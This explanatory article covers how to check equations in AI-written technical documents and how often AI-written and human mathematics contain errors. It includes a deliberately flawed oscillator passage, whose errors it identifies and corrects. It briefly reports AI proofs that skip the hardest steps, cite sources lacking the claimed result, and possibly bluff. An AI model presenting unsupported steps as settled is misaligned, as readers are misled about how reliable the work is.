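# Checking AI-written equations and notation in technical documents

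## What makes an equation in a document correct

Large language models now write papers, reports and textbook chapters full of equations. Checking these documents takes more than ordinary proofreading, because a wrong equation usually looks much like a right one. It may differ only by a sign or a missing factor of two. People make these mistakes too, but a model can produce fluent mathematics faster than anyone can read it, and the fluency is little evidence that the formulas are correct.

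The word "correct" also covers several things. An equation may print badly, contain an undefined letter, or be false. It may be copied wrongly from a book, or be true but irrelevant to the argument around it. A check that finds one fault can miss the others. A small example from physics can illustrate all of these faults.

### The oscillator passage

A damped driven oscillator is a mass on a spring that moves through something resistant, such as air or oil, while an outside force pushes it back and forth. A playground swing with a friend pushing is roughly one. The size of the motion depends on the rhythm of the pushes, and the rhythm that produces the largest motion is the resonance frequency. Here is a passage on the subject of the kind a model might write, with three errors in it:

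> A spring of stiffness k holds a mass m. A drag force −cẋ slows the mass and a force F₀ cos ωt drives it, so mẍ + cẋ + kx = F₀ cos ωt. The natural frequency ω₀ is given by ω₀² = k/m, and the damping rate is γ = c/(2m). Once the motion has settled, its amplitude is A = F₀ / √[(k − mω²)² + cω]. The amplitude is greatest at the resonance frequency ωᵣ, where ωᵣ² = ω₀² + 2γ². If m = 1 kg, c = 2 kg/s and k = 25 N/m, then ω₀ = 5 rad/s and the damping rate is γ = c/m = 2 s⁻¹. The resonance frequency follows from ωᵣ² = ω₀² − 2γ² = 25 − 8 = 17, so ωᵣ ≈ 4.12 rad/s.

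(Here x is the position of the mass, ẋ its velocity and ẍ its acceleration. Frequencies are in radians per second, and 2π radians make one full cycle.)

The right answer is about 4.80 rad/s, and finding it does not require γ. The correct amplitude formula has (cω)² under the root where the passage has cω. The amplitude is greatest where the expression under the root, (k − mω²)² + c²ω², is smallest. Setting its derivative with respect to ω² to zero gives −2m(k − mω²) + c² = 0, so ωᵣ² = k/m − c²/(2m²) = 25 − 2 = 23.

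Replacing c with γ can cause trouble because physicists define γ in two ways, both correct. *Driven Oscillations* (Williams, 2017), a set of MIT lecture notes, defines γ as the drag coefficient divided by 2m. The chapter *Resonance* in The Feynman Lectures on Physics uses c = mγ, so γ is c/m. Each choice is a convention, meaning a decision about the sign or scale of a quantity that determines the correct form of later equations. Substituting c = 2mγ into the result above gives ωᵣ² = ω₀² − 2γ², and substituting c = mγ gives ωᵣ² = ω₀² − γ²/2. With the numbers in the passage, γ is 1 s⁻¹ under the first convention and 2 s⁻¹ under the second, and both formulas give 23.

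The passage defines γ as c/(2m) in its first paragraph and as c/m in its second, then puts the second value into the formula that belongs to the first. This is notation drift, a symbol changing its form or meaning within one document without notice. Here it changes the calculated resonance from 4.80 to 4.12 rad/s. Both definitions and the formula are standard, and the only error is combining them. Authors can make this mistake much less likely by stating the convention where they use it. The University of Virginia lecture notes *Driven Oscillator* write the damping rate as λ, following the physicist Lev Landau, and add that the drag force is then 2λm times the velocity, so the reader doesn't have to guess the definition. This is Williams's convention with a different letter.

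The other two errors are simpler. The missing square on cω makes the amplitude formula physically invalid, because (k − mω²)² has units of (N/m)² and cω has units of N/m, so they can't be added. A calculator will still return a result because it processes only the numbers. For a driving force of 1 N at resonance, the faulty formula gives 0.27, while the correct amplitude is 0.10 m.

Checking units doesn't catch the incorrect plus sign in ωᵣ² = ω₀² + 2γ², because ω₀² and γ² have the same units. With γ = 1 s⁻¹, the faulty formula gives a resonant frequency of about 5.20 rad/s, which is above the natural frequency, although damping should make it lower. The second paragraph of the passage happens to have the minus sign, so an attentive reader could notice the inconsistency.

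To test AI reviewing systems, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted errors of this kind in real papers and graded them from subtle to blatant in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026). They counted a flipped sign on a minor term as subtle and a dimensional absurdity as blatant, so the plus sign would fall at the subtle end of their scale and the missing square at the blatant end. Even a subtle error can do harm. A single sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three mathematics manuscripts, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

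### Six requirements

An equation in a technical document has to meet six requirements:

1. The LaTeX compiles.
2. The formula displays as the author intended.
3. Every symbol has a definition and keeps its meaning.
4. The equation is true under those definitions.
5. It agrees with the source it cites.
6. It supports the step that uses it.

They run roughly from the cheapest to check to the most expensive. Meeting one of them is no guarantee of meeting the next.

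Authors write most mathematical documents in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and a program compiles their code into a finished page. A missing brace may stop the program with an error message, but a successful run shows only that the code follows LaTeX's grammar. For example, someone who wants the square root of ω₀² − 2γ² might type `\sqrt\omega_0^2 - 2\gamma^2`. This compiles, but the root sign on the page covers only the ω, because the code lacks braces around the whole expression.

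Even when a formula looks right, the code behind it carries very little information about what the symbols mean. *Mathematical Language Processing Project* (2014), an early attempt to match symbols with their definitions automatically, ran into this problem repeatedly. People used the formula code for typesetting and neglected its features for expressing meaning. The small 2 in σ² could be a power or part of the symbol's name. Some authors defined T in the text, then used T_before and T_after in formulas without defining either. *Identifier Namespaces in Mathematical Notation* (2016) uses the term "dangling identifiers" for symbols that appear in formulas but are not defined anywhere in the document.

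A symbol with two definitions can mislead readers more than an undefined one, because they have no reason to stop. Some double use is harmless because the context makes the meaning clear. E stands for energy in one field and expected value in another, and few readers confuse them. *Verifiable Auto-Formalization of Mathematics Using a Relaxed Natural Formal Language* (2026) gives the example of |x|, which is the absolute value if x is a number and the number of elements if x is a set. In the oscillator passage, the context doesn't show which meaning of γ is intended, because both are damping rates with units of s⁻¹ and belong in the same place in the same equation. Under the Wikipedia annotation rules in *Fast Linking of Mathematical Wikidata Entities in Wikipedia Articles Using Annotation Recommendation* (2021), editors should avoid giving one symbol different meanings within an article,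 which is sound advice for any technical document.

An equation can use symbols consistently and still be false. If the passage kept γ = c/(2m) throughout, ωᵣ² = ω₀² + 2γ² would be clear and well defined but wrong. Other equations hold only under a condition that the text leaves out. Williams notes that the resonance formula needs ω₀² to be greater than 2γ². The passage meets this condition, since ω₀² is 25 and 2γ² is 2. If the drag coefficient were raised to 8 kg/s, however, 2γ² would be 32, the formula would involve the square root of a negative number, and the amplitude would be greatest at zero frequency.

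A missing condition is easy to overlook when the mathematics around it is persuasive. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), a researcher's account of doing mathematics with an AI model, describes a proposed theorem relating the coefficients at the two ends of an interval. The model gave a believable proof, but the theorem needed another condition, and the researcher found the false step only by going through the proof carefully. Another time, the model assumed that a second derivative never changes sign, then treated it as constant, an error that a reader might miss when skimming.

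A true equation may disagree with the source cited for it, and an equation copied exactly from a source may be wrong in its new context. The equation ωᵣ² = ω₀² − 2γ² is true when γ = c/(2m), but a document that cited the chapter in The Feynman Lectures on Physics for it would send readers to a text that uses γ = c/m. The amplitude formula in that chapter has the term γ²ω², which is right for its definition of γ. Someone who copies the formula unchanged into the first paragraph of the oscillator passage, where γ is half as large, gets an amplitude at resonance of 0.19 m for a force of 1 N instead of the correct 0.10 m. The two formulas would look identical, so a useful source check has to compare the definitions and conditions as well.

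Finally, an equation can be true and match its source exactly but still be the wrong one for the argument. Williams also derives the frequency at which a lightly damped oscillator swings without a driving force, √(ω₀² − γ²), which is about 4.90 rad/s for the mass and spring in the passage. If a model accurately quoted this formula from Williams but presented it as the resonance frequency, the value would be off by only 2%, so it would look reasonable, and the citation would be real. To see the error, a reader would have to recognize that the argument depends on the frequency of greatest amplitude under a driving force.

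### Tools, and how to count what they find

Two kinds of software can help check whether an equation is true. A computer algebra system, such as SymPy or Mathematica, manipulates formulas symbolically, so it can differentiate the amplitude formula and solve for the frequency at which the amplitude peaks. A proof assistant, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. For both, a person or another program must first translate the equation into the software's language, which means choosing a meaning for γ. This translation can be wrong even if every later step is correct. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), which examines whether statements written for proof assistants match the originals in words, includes a separate test for mismatched conventions.

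An AI reviewer is a language model, with or without such tools, that reads a document and reports errors. How good is it? The answer takes more than one number, because a reviewer can fail by missing errors and also by reporting errors that do not exist. Suppose a document contains 100 equations, of which 10 are wrong, and the reviewer reports 12:

| | Equation is wrong | Equation is right | Total |
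|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reports an error | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Reviewer reports nothing | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of actual errors that the reviewer reports, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of its reports that are real errors, here 8 of 12, or 67%. The false-positive rate is the share of correct equations that it reports as errors, here 4 of 90, or 4.4%.

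That last figure can be misleading because it sounds small. In a document with 1,000 equations, again with 10 wrong, a reviewer with the same detection and false-positive rates still finds 8 of the errors but raises 44 false alarms, so precision drops to 15%. Whoever follows up the reports will spend most of their time on correct equations.

Published figures need the same care because researchers use different denominators. Zubeldia and colleagues ran each reviewer on copies of papers with no inserted errors, and defined the false-positive rate as the share of its reports on those copies that were clearly false. The reviewer in the table above has a false-positive rate of 4.4% per correct equation, but dividing by its number of reports would give 33% (4 of 12).

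Detection rates are hard to measure because nobody knows how many errors an ordinary paper contains. Researchers usually get around this by planting errors so that they know the total. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used two experiments to measure a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5. For precision, human experts examined 316 reports on 60 published papers and confirmed 263 of the reports, or 83.2%. For recall, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found an average of 60% of them over three runs. The two percentages come from different documents and quite possibly cover different kinds of mistake.

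Planted errors may also be unlike the ones that authors make, as *K2-Horizon* (2026) cautions. The report, which covers a family of open-source language models and includes a new benchmark for reviewing research mathematics, also describes a tendency of models to confuse important errors with harmless typos, since either may involve only a couple of symbols. A simple count of errors found hides this confusion, because a reviewer that reports a misprinted equation number but misses the plus sign in the resonance formula gets the same score as one that does the opposite.

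## How often AI-written mathematics contains mistakes

A single release of AI-written mathematics has produced error rates of both 0.4% and 100%. Both can be right because the lower rate counts papers that the publisher withdrew, while the higher rate counts papers with any nontrivial mistake. Rates for papers written mostly by people vary almost as much. An error rate therefore means little unless readers know what counted as a mistake and how thoroughly the papers were checked.

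### The October 2026 release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems, produced by an internal model. It withdrew three of them the next day. One manuscript had a sign of +1 where its convention gives −1. According to the announcement that Retraction Watch reported, this error invalidated an argument in that manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. The mix-up over γ in the oscillator passage was the same kind of mistake.

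*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) records that OpenAI also revised fourteen manuscripts within days. In *On mass-produced math*, a commentary written four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) say the fourteen needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at the frontier.

Three of the 722 manuscripts is 0.4%, and the seventeen together make 2.4%. Both figures are lower bounds, because a manuscript is counted only after somebody has found a mistake in it and OpenAI has acted. Four days is very little time for that, as the manuscript on the Riemann zeta function alone has 199 pages. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, according to Liu. In its description of the collection, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", meaning results without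 a computer-checked proof.

The number of withdrawn papers also overstates the number of separate mistakes. One wrong sign led to all three withdrawals, because the manuscripts build on one another. Leech and colleagues point to a 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has solutions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so a mistake in either could invalidate it too.

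The 100% figure comes from a closer review of eleven of the manuscripts. OSVerify, a reviewing system in which one AI agent proposes errors and another tries to rule out false alarms, found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Liu reports that OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, that experts confirmed them, and that the main conclusions still held after revision. Liu works with the developers of OSVerify and has an interest in its success, so the experts' confirmation is the important part of this evidence.

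All eleven papers checked contained a nontrivial mistake. If they were a random sample, this would imply with 95% confidence that at least 76% of the manuscripts contained one, since 0.76^11 is about 0.05. But these papers all claim progress on central problems and may be longer and harder than the rest, so 76% can't be used as an estimate for the whole release. Still, a true rate near 2.4% is hard to believe unless whoever chose the eleven papers already suspected they contained mistakes.

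### Errors in the main result

A mistake somewhere in a paper is much more common than a false main result. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten earlier results that OpenAI announced on August 1, 2026, with at least one assessment for each result. No confirmed substantive error remained in any of the ten main results. The main conclusions of the eleven preprints also held. However, all ten results came with computer-checked proofs, so they are a poor guide to documents without such proofs.

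The audit also separates confirmed errors from three weaker findings: an unresolved gap, where a necessary step lacks enough justification; an omitted derivation that a reader could supply without changing the claim; and a review that wasn't deep enough to reach a judgment. Two assessments of the eighth result, a sharp inequality related to a conjecture about volume, confirmed no errors, but one recommended major revision because several steps were too compressed to check. This chapter therefore adds nothing to a count of confirmed errors, though it would add to a count of places where a reader can't follow the proof.

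One error in the record turned out not to exist. An early audit reported a reversed condition in a lemma, a supporting result, in the sixth chapter. The chapter is about quantum parallel repetition, which concerns the chance of winning many rounds of a game at once. The manuscript has the condition

(1/(n − |D|)) Σ P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ,

where the sum runs over the rounds i outside a set D. The bar over W means "not", so the formula concerns the average chance of failure in the remaining rounds, given success in the rounds in D. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which turned failure into success. The objection made sense for the altered formula, and a reader could even construct a counterexample to it. The auditors withdrew it once they saw the bar in the typeset manuscript. Had they left it in, the apparent error rate for the ten main results would have been 10%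 instead of zero.

These rates also describe work that had already been filtered. The 372 problems in the October release came from about 4,000 that the model attempted, so readers of the manuscripts don't see most of its failures. The First Proof exercise was less filtered. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research for AI systems to prove. Liu reports that expert reviewers judged OpenAI's solutions correct for about five of the ten, and that a majority of assessors accepted six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia. The systems may have left some of the other problems unanswered, so these results don't give an exact rate of false proofs. Sienicki and Sienicki add that OpenAI first considered one of its attempts likely correct, then reassessed it after criticism from experts and others.

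Models have improved a good deal since February, but filtering still has an effect. Someone who pastes a model's first attempt at a derivation into a report is closer to the First Proof situation than to the October release, so the 2.4% figure could make them far too confident.

### Papers written mostly by people

Papers written by people also contain many mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues ran their GPT-5 checker on 2,500 machine learning papers published between 2018 and 2025 at two leading conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and in the journal TMLR. The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers. Mistakes in formulas, derivations and proofs made up 54% of those reported, or about 2.5 per paper.

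Most of the reported mistakes were minor, but 24% of papers at ICLR, 31% at NeurIPS and 36% at TMLR had at least one that might affect the results or their interpretation. One paper claimed that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices must be positive semidefinite, which is false in general. A second paper divided one probability density by another, although the first distribution put all its probability on a single action and so had no density. That mistake invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

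The number of reports per NeurIPS paper also rose, from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices could explain part of this, because conference rules on where to put them changed. But the number still rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. Language models came into wide use during the same years, so the later papers are not a purely human baseline.

Experts had to judge which reported mistakes were real, and severity was harder to settle than correctness. Of the 263 mistakes they confirmed, the experts classified 86 as substantive and the checker classified 76, but only 62 were on both lists. A figure for "papers with a serious error" can therefore vary considerably depending on which person or program judges severity.

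The false alarms often came from misread notation, before the checker did any mathematics. In one case, text extraction removed the square root from a convergence rate of 1/√n, and the checker objected to the resulting 1/n. The missing bar in the August audit was the same problem. In another case, a paper defined Z as a probability vector, but the checker reported an error, probably because authors usually use z for something else. AI-written papers may cause more of these false alarms. Liu lists unconventional notation among the weaknesses of papers from Danus, a system of AI agents that proves theorems.

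The checker also proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes. Human reviewers judged 157 of these fixes (75.8%) correct and the other 50 wrong or inadequate. An author who accepted every suggestion would have corrected about 65% of the 240 mistakes, and might have damaged correct passages that the checker had wrongly flagged.

### Estimating the number of real errors

A raw count of reports includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors. Multiplying the reports by precision, the share of reports that are real errors, removes the false alarms. The real errors that remain are only the ones the checker found, so dividing by the detection rate gives an estimate of the total:

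real errors ≈ reports × precision ÷ detection rate

For the imaginary reviewer in the previous section, with 12 reports, the calculation gives 12 × 0.667 ÷ 0.8 = 10, the correct number. For Bianchi and colleagues' checker, it gives 4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60, or about 6.5 errors per paper. The checker misses more errors than it falsely reports, so the true total is probably higher than the raw count. When precision and the detection rate are equal, the two corrections cancel and the raw count is about right.

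The same method can estimate mathematical errors alone. The checker reported about 2.5 of these per paper and found 66.7% of the planted ones. Assuming its overall precision of 83.2% also applies to mathematics, the estimate is 2.5 × 0.832 ÷ 0.667, or about 3.1 per paper. Converting this to a rate per equation would require knowing how many equations the papers contain. The rate would be about three errors per hundred equations if a paper had 100 equations, and about one per hundred if it had 300. These rates are rough because some of the mistakes are in the logic of a proof rather than in an equation.

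The estimate of 6.5 errors per paper is uncertain because its detection rate comes from only 90 planted errors. Sampling error alone could put that rate anywhere from about 50% to 70%, which would give between 7.8 and 5.5 errors per paper. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. If the checker found only 40% of natural errors, the estimate would be 9.7. The precision figure is uncertain too, because experts checked only papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially substantive mistake. Its reports on other papers might be right more or less often.

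In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) used a system built with GPT-5 and Claude to scan mathematics papers on arXiv, an online repository. The system tried to prove a paper's results itself, then compared its argument with the paper's. It reported errors in 3.6% of papers in geometric topology, 6.1% in category theory, 9.6% in numerical analysis, 11.4% in dynamical systems and 13.6% in the history category. These figures are hard to interpret because Rivin gives no measured precision or detection rate, so the formula can't be applied to them.

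The scan's numbers are also inconsistent. Rivin puts the total at over 37,000 papers in one place and over 65,000 in another, while the table of results adds up to 48,996. The error rate for category theory appears as both 6.1% and 0%.

Some of the reports themselves look doubtful. The scan listed errors in seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, but in four cases the verdict was that both Euler and the AI were wrong. In one, the system gave a series with the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on as an example with unbounded gaps between exponents, although its gaps are never larger than 2. Another of the seven verdicts was that Euler's paper was incomplete, which many readers wouldn't count as an error.

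The reports from a much smaller check were better supported. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported a mistake in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician, confirmed all five. One was in a calculation in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper that the author had long doubted. The five correct reports are encouraging, but they don't show whether the AI missed mistakes in the other papers.

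### The fall in August 2026

MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, used a narrower definition of an error in October 2026. Its researchers asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems of papers on arXiv and search for explicit counterexamples, meaning cases in which a theorem fails. They then verified each counterexample and graded its severity. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, gives the results in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians:

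| Outcome | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: intent is clear, but the literal statement fails | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The search finds only false theorems, so a paper with a wrong sign in a derivation, or a bad proof of a true theorem, can still appear in the first row. The 5.9% therefore doesn't estimate how many papers contain mistakes, and it isn't comparable with the 24% to 36% of machine learning papers that Bianchi and colleagues' checker marked as having a potentially substantive mistake.

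The fall in major errors is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the later figure represents only two papers. At the earlier rate, about eight papers would have had major errors, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would have been roughly 1%. A true rate of up to about 5% is still compatible with the later result. The evidence for an overall change is stronger, because the share of papers with any counterexample fell from 64% to 39%.

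Gehrunger thinks the rate of major errors probably fell because some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Many colleagues have told Gehrunger privately that they do this. More than a quarter of arXiv papers in August and September acknowledged AI use. But even if a quarter of the papers had no major errors and the rest kept the earlier rate, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 4.5%. For AI checks to explain the whole fall, authors would have to be using them much more often than they acknowledge. Chance may also explain some of the fall.

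AI checks can also make the fall in errors look larger than it is. Suppose a set of papers has ten false theorems and a model can find six of them. If the authors run that model and fix all six, a researcher who later uses a similar model will find none of the four that remain. The measured error rate drops to zero, while the true number of false theorems drops by only 60%. The detection rate has also fallen to zero because the easy errors are gone, so using the old rate in the correction formula would give the wrong answer.

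Gehrunger also offers a less reassuring possibility. More of the recent papers are partly AI-generated, and a model may have more trouble finding errors in an argument that a model wrote, so the rate of detected errors could fall without any improvement in the papers. Human experts could test the two explanations by examining a sample of the later papers. They should find fewer errors than in the earlier papers if authors' checks are responsible, and about as many or more if the model has become worse at finding errors.

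### Comparing AI-written and human-written papers

The rates so far count quite different things:

| Documents | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 722 OpenAI manuscripts, October 2026 | Withdrawn or revised within days | 2.4% of manuscripts |
| 11 OpenAI preprints (OSVerify, reported by Liu) | Any nontrivial mistake, confirmed by experts | 100% of preprints |
| 10 OpenAI results, August 2026 (Sienicki and Sienicki) | A confirmed error in the main result | 0% of results |
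| 2,500 machine learning papers (Bianchi and colleagues) | Any objective mistake reported by AI | 4.66 per paper |
| 48,996 mathematics papers (Rivin) | An error reported by AI | About 10% of papers |
| 656 mathematics papers (MathArena) | A counterexample to a central claim | 5.9% of papers |

The rates in this table are weak evidence of whether AI-written papers are more or less reliable than human ones, because the papers were checked in different ways. The 2.4% for AI-written papers depends on who happened to read the manuscripts in the days after their release, while the 5.9% for human papers comes from a systematic search. The 100% for AI-written papers comes from OSVerify, which examined eleven ambitious papers closely, while the 10% for human papers comes from Rivin's system, which scanned tens of thousands.

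A fair comparison would run the same checker on AI-written and human-written papers of similar length and difficulty, and have experts verify the reported errors without knowing who wrote each paper. It would also measure the checker's detection rate separately for each group, in case Gehrunger is right that AI-written errors are harder for a model to find.

Research papers are also an imperfect guide to the reports, surveys and textbook chapters that models now write. A survey mostly restates known formulas, so it needs fewer new proofs, but it brings together sources that may define the same symbol differently. A search for counterexamples could find no fault in any theorem in such a document and still miss a γ whose meaning changes between chapters.

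## Why long, multi-part tasks go wrong more often than short ones

A model that gets 99% of its steps right has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake. If each of n steps is right with probability p, and a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, the probability that all n are right is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. It falls quickly as the steps add up:

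| Chance that each step is right | All right over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A model that makes an error once in 100 steps and one that makes an error once in 1,000 look almost the same over ten steps. Over 500 steps, the first will almost never produce a flawless document, while the second will more often than not. A good result on a one-page derivation is therefore weak evidence that a model can write a textbook chapter without errors.

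Real documents rarely fit the formula pⁿ neatly, because some steps are much harder than others, models go back and fix mistakes, and a single wrong definition can cause errors throughout a chapter.

### Mistakes come in clusters

Suppose a model writes ten documents of 100 steps each and makes ten mistakes in all, an error rate of 1%. If the mistakes fall at random, three or four documents will have none. If all ten fall in one document, perhaps because the model is weak on that subject, the other nine will have none. The error rate per step is the same in both cases, so pⁿ can greatly underestimate the share of flawless documents.

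Repeated attempts at the same problem show how strong this clustering can be. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized, all still open in August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean. With one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the other four models resolved none. Further attempts with Astra, some on larger budgets, brought its total to five.

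Astra disproved one of these conjectures, about infinite graphs, in all six of its attempts, using three distinct arguments. It proved another in all four attempts. It made 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures and resolved none of them. Across the conjectures that Astra tried more than once, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7%. If every attempt had that chance of success, Astra would succeed in six out of six attempts on a given conjecture only about once in seven million times. The budgets and settings varied, but hardly enough to explain this difference. Success depended mostly on the problem, and retrying after a failure usually led to another failure.

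Mistakes also cluster in the hard steps of a document, so pⁿ slightly overestimates the chance that everything is right. If 95 routine steps are each right 99.9% of the time and five hard steps are each right 82% of the time, the average is still 99%, but the chance that all 100 are right is 34%, not the 37% that pⁿ gives. Making sure the five hard steps are right raises that chance to 91%, while doing the same for the 95 routine steps raises it only to 37%.

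In the second round of First Proof, in June 2026, referees found that AI solutions tended to work through the routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest steps (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Sometimes the justification for a key claim was an appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation of a paper that didn't contain the result. The amount of detail in an AI-written proof is therefore a poor guide to which steps are reliable, and may draw a reader's attention away from the ones that most need checking.

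### When the writer corrects itself

If a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finds and fixes four of every five mistakes, its accuracy per step rises to 99.8%, and its chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 37% to 82%. This assumes that the model doesn't introduce errors into correct steps while revising, and that it catches hard mistakes as often as easy ones. In the example with five hard steps, a model that caught every routine slip but no hard mistakes would still have only a 37% chance of finishing without an error.

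*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that corrects its own solutions. One part writes a solution, another looks for flaws and a third revises, and this repeats until the checker approves a solution or the system reaches a limit on attempts. The researchers found that a model could recognize flaws it had overlooked while writing if they separated the checking from the reasoning that produced the answer. They suggest this may be because training rewards a model for guessing or bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong answer look better supported than it is. Either would be a reason to start the check afresh.

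First Proof offers a rough comparison of the same models with and without such help. ProofCouncil, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, uses an OpenAI model at its core and consults models from other companies when that model gets stuck. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that ProofCouncil solved six or seven of the ten problems in June, while ChatGPT-5.5 Pro alone solved four or five. In October, ProofCouncil solved nine and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 in October, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra, according to First Proof (2026).

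A gap of two problems out of ten could be luck, although it appeared in both rounds. Adding components around a model doesn't always help. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that MerLean, another system that uses GPT-6 Astra, solved only four of the October problems.

A system that checks its work can also decline to answer. For someone assembling a document, a missing answer is much easier to handle than a wrong proof that looks finished. Anthropic's entry in October, Siege, submitted solutions to five problems and got three right. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia returned answers to fewer than 60%. More than 82% of those answers were correct, which still means that up to 18% of the answers Aletheia had approved were wrong.

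### When one step supports the others

A mistake in one formula doesn't affect other formulas that don't depend on it. A reference list of 100 independent formulas, each with a 99% chance of being correct, contains 99 correct formulas on average, so a reader who needs only one will probably get the right one.

Now suppose the 100 formulas form a chain, each derived from the one before. The fiftieth is sound only if the first fifty steps are all right, and the probability of that is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Adding up the corresponding probabilities for all 100 formulas gives an average of only 63 sound ones. The chance that all 100 are right is 37% for both the list and the chain, but a mistake in the chain also makes every later formula unsound.

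An error in a definition can do even more damage, because a whole document may depend on that definition. If the oscillator passage opened a chapter, and every later equation took its value of γ from the faulty second paragraph, one mistake would produce dozens of wrong results. A reviewer could fairly report this as one error or as dozens. In October, one wrong sign in an OpenAI manuscript invalidated two other manuscripts that relied on it.

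Dependence between equations can also help a reader notice errors, because connected equations can contradict each other, as the two resonance formulas in the oscillator passage do. A reader can't catch an error this way when the formula is isolated in a list.

In one of the June First Proof problems, a single false lemma outweighed a good deal of correct work. The task was to find the values of q for which a weighted average of coin flips, each landing heads with probability q, is at least q with probability at least q, whatever the weights. The system from the University of California, Los Angeles correctly settled every value above one third. For smaller values it relied on a lemma to which the referees found an explicit counterexample, and all three recommended rejection. Among small values, ProofCouncil covered only particular ones, such as 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, but what it proved was sound,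 and its three referees asked only for minor revisions.

The mathematicians who contributed another of the June problems estimated the odds step by step. A solver had to see that the answer was yes, construct a certain map, and verify that the map was well defined. They gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60–70% chance on the first two steps together and 40–50% on the verification. If the verification figure assumes that the earlier steps are right, the chance of a complete proof is 24–35%. This calculation multiplies unequal probabilities instead of using pⁿ, but it also shows that failure is likely with only three steps.

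### Scoring the whole or the parts

Whether a long task looks like a success depends heavily on how people score it. The list of 100 formulas scores 99% on average if each correct formula earns credit, but it has only a 37% chance of passing if a single mistake means failure. Partial credit makes sense for a list that readers will consult one formula at a time, but it can be misleading for a proof, because a proof with one false step may prove nothing.

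Aletheia's best-known score is the 95.1% that human experts gave it on the advanced set of IMO-ProofBench, which has 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The score includes partial credit, since 28 perfect proofs out of 30 would be 93.3% and 29 would be 96.7%. Aletheia returned solutions to 29 problems and averaged 98.3% on those, so it lost most of its missing marks on the one it left unanswered.

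At the other extreme, FrontierMath Erdős accepts only a complete proof or disproof that Lean has checked. It gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, though mathematicians would often value that result. A model could also have a correct argument and fail because it couldn't translate it into Lean within the budget. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that scores may therefore substantially understate mathematical ability. Between these extremes, *OpenProblemBench* (2026) uses 82 open problems and scores both complete solutions and useful partial progress.

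First Proof changed its scoring between rounds. In June, the editors placed each solution in one of four categories, from "essentially flawless" to rejection, and counted the top two as passes. A solution could pass with small errors if the referees were confident that any expert could fix them without another review. In October, scores ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or better counted as correct. Blank answers and openly partial ones scored zero on correctness, while wrong ones could score below zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the negative scores make the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the test.

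The October referees also scored exposition and the crediting of earlier work separately, and their scores show how much a second requirement can lower a result. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations, so at most four met both standards. ProofCouncil had nine correct solutions and seven with adequate citations, so six or seven met both. A technical document usually has to meet both standards and several more, but a headline correctness score measures only the first.

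### Length, difficulty and dependence

Longer tasks usually have harder parts that depend more on each other. A lower score on long tasks could therefore come from the number of parts, their difficulty or their dependence on each other. Most benchmarks can't separate these causes because all three increase together.

An older test of LaTeX writing illustrates the problem. Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *TeXpert*, gave models written instructions for producing pieces of scientific documents, such as tables, equations and bibliographies. GPT-4o had the best overall result:

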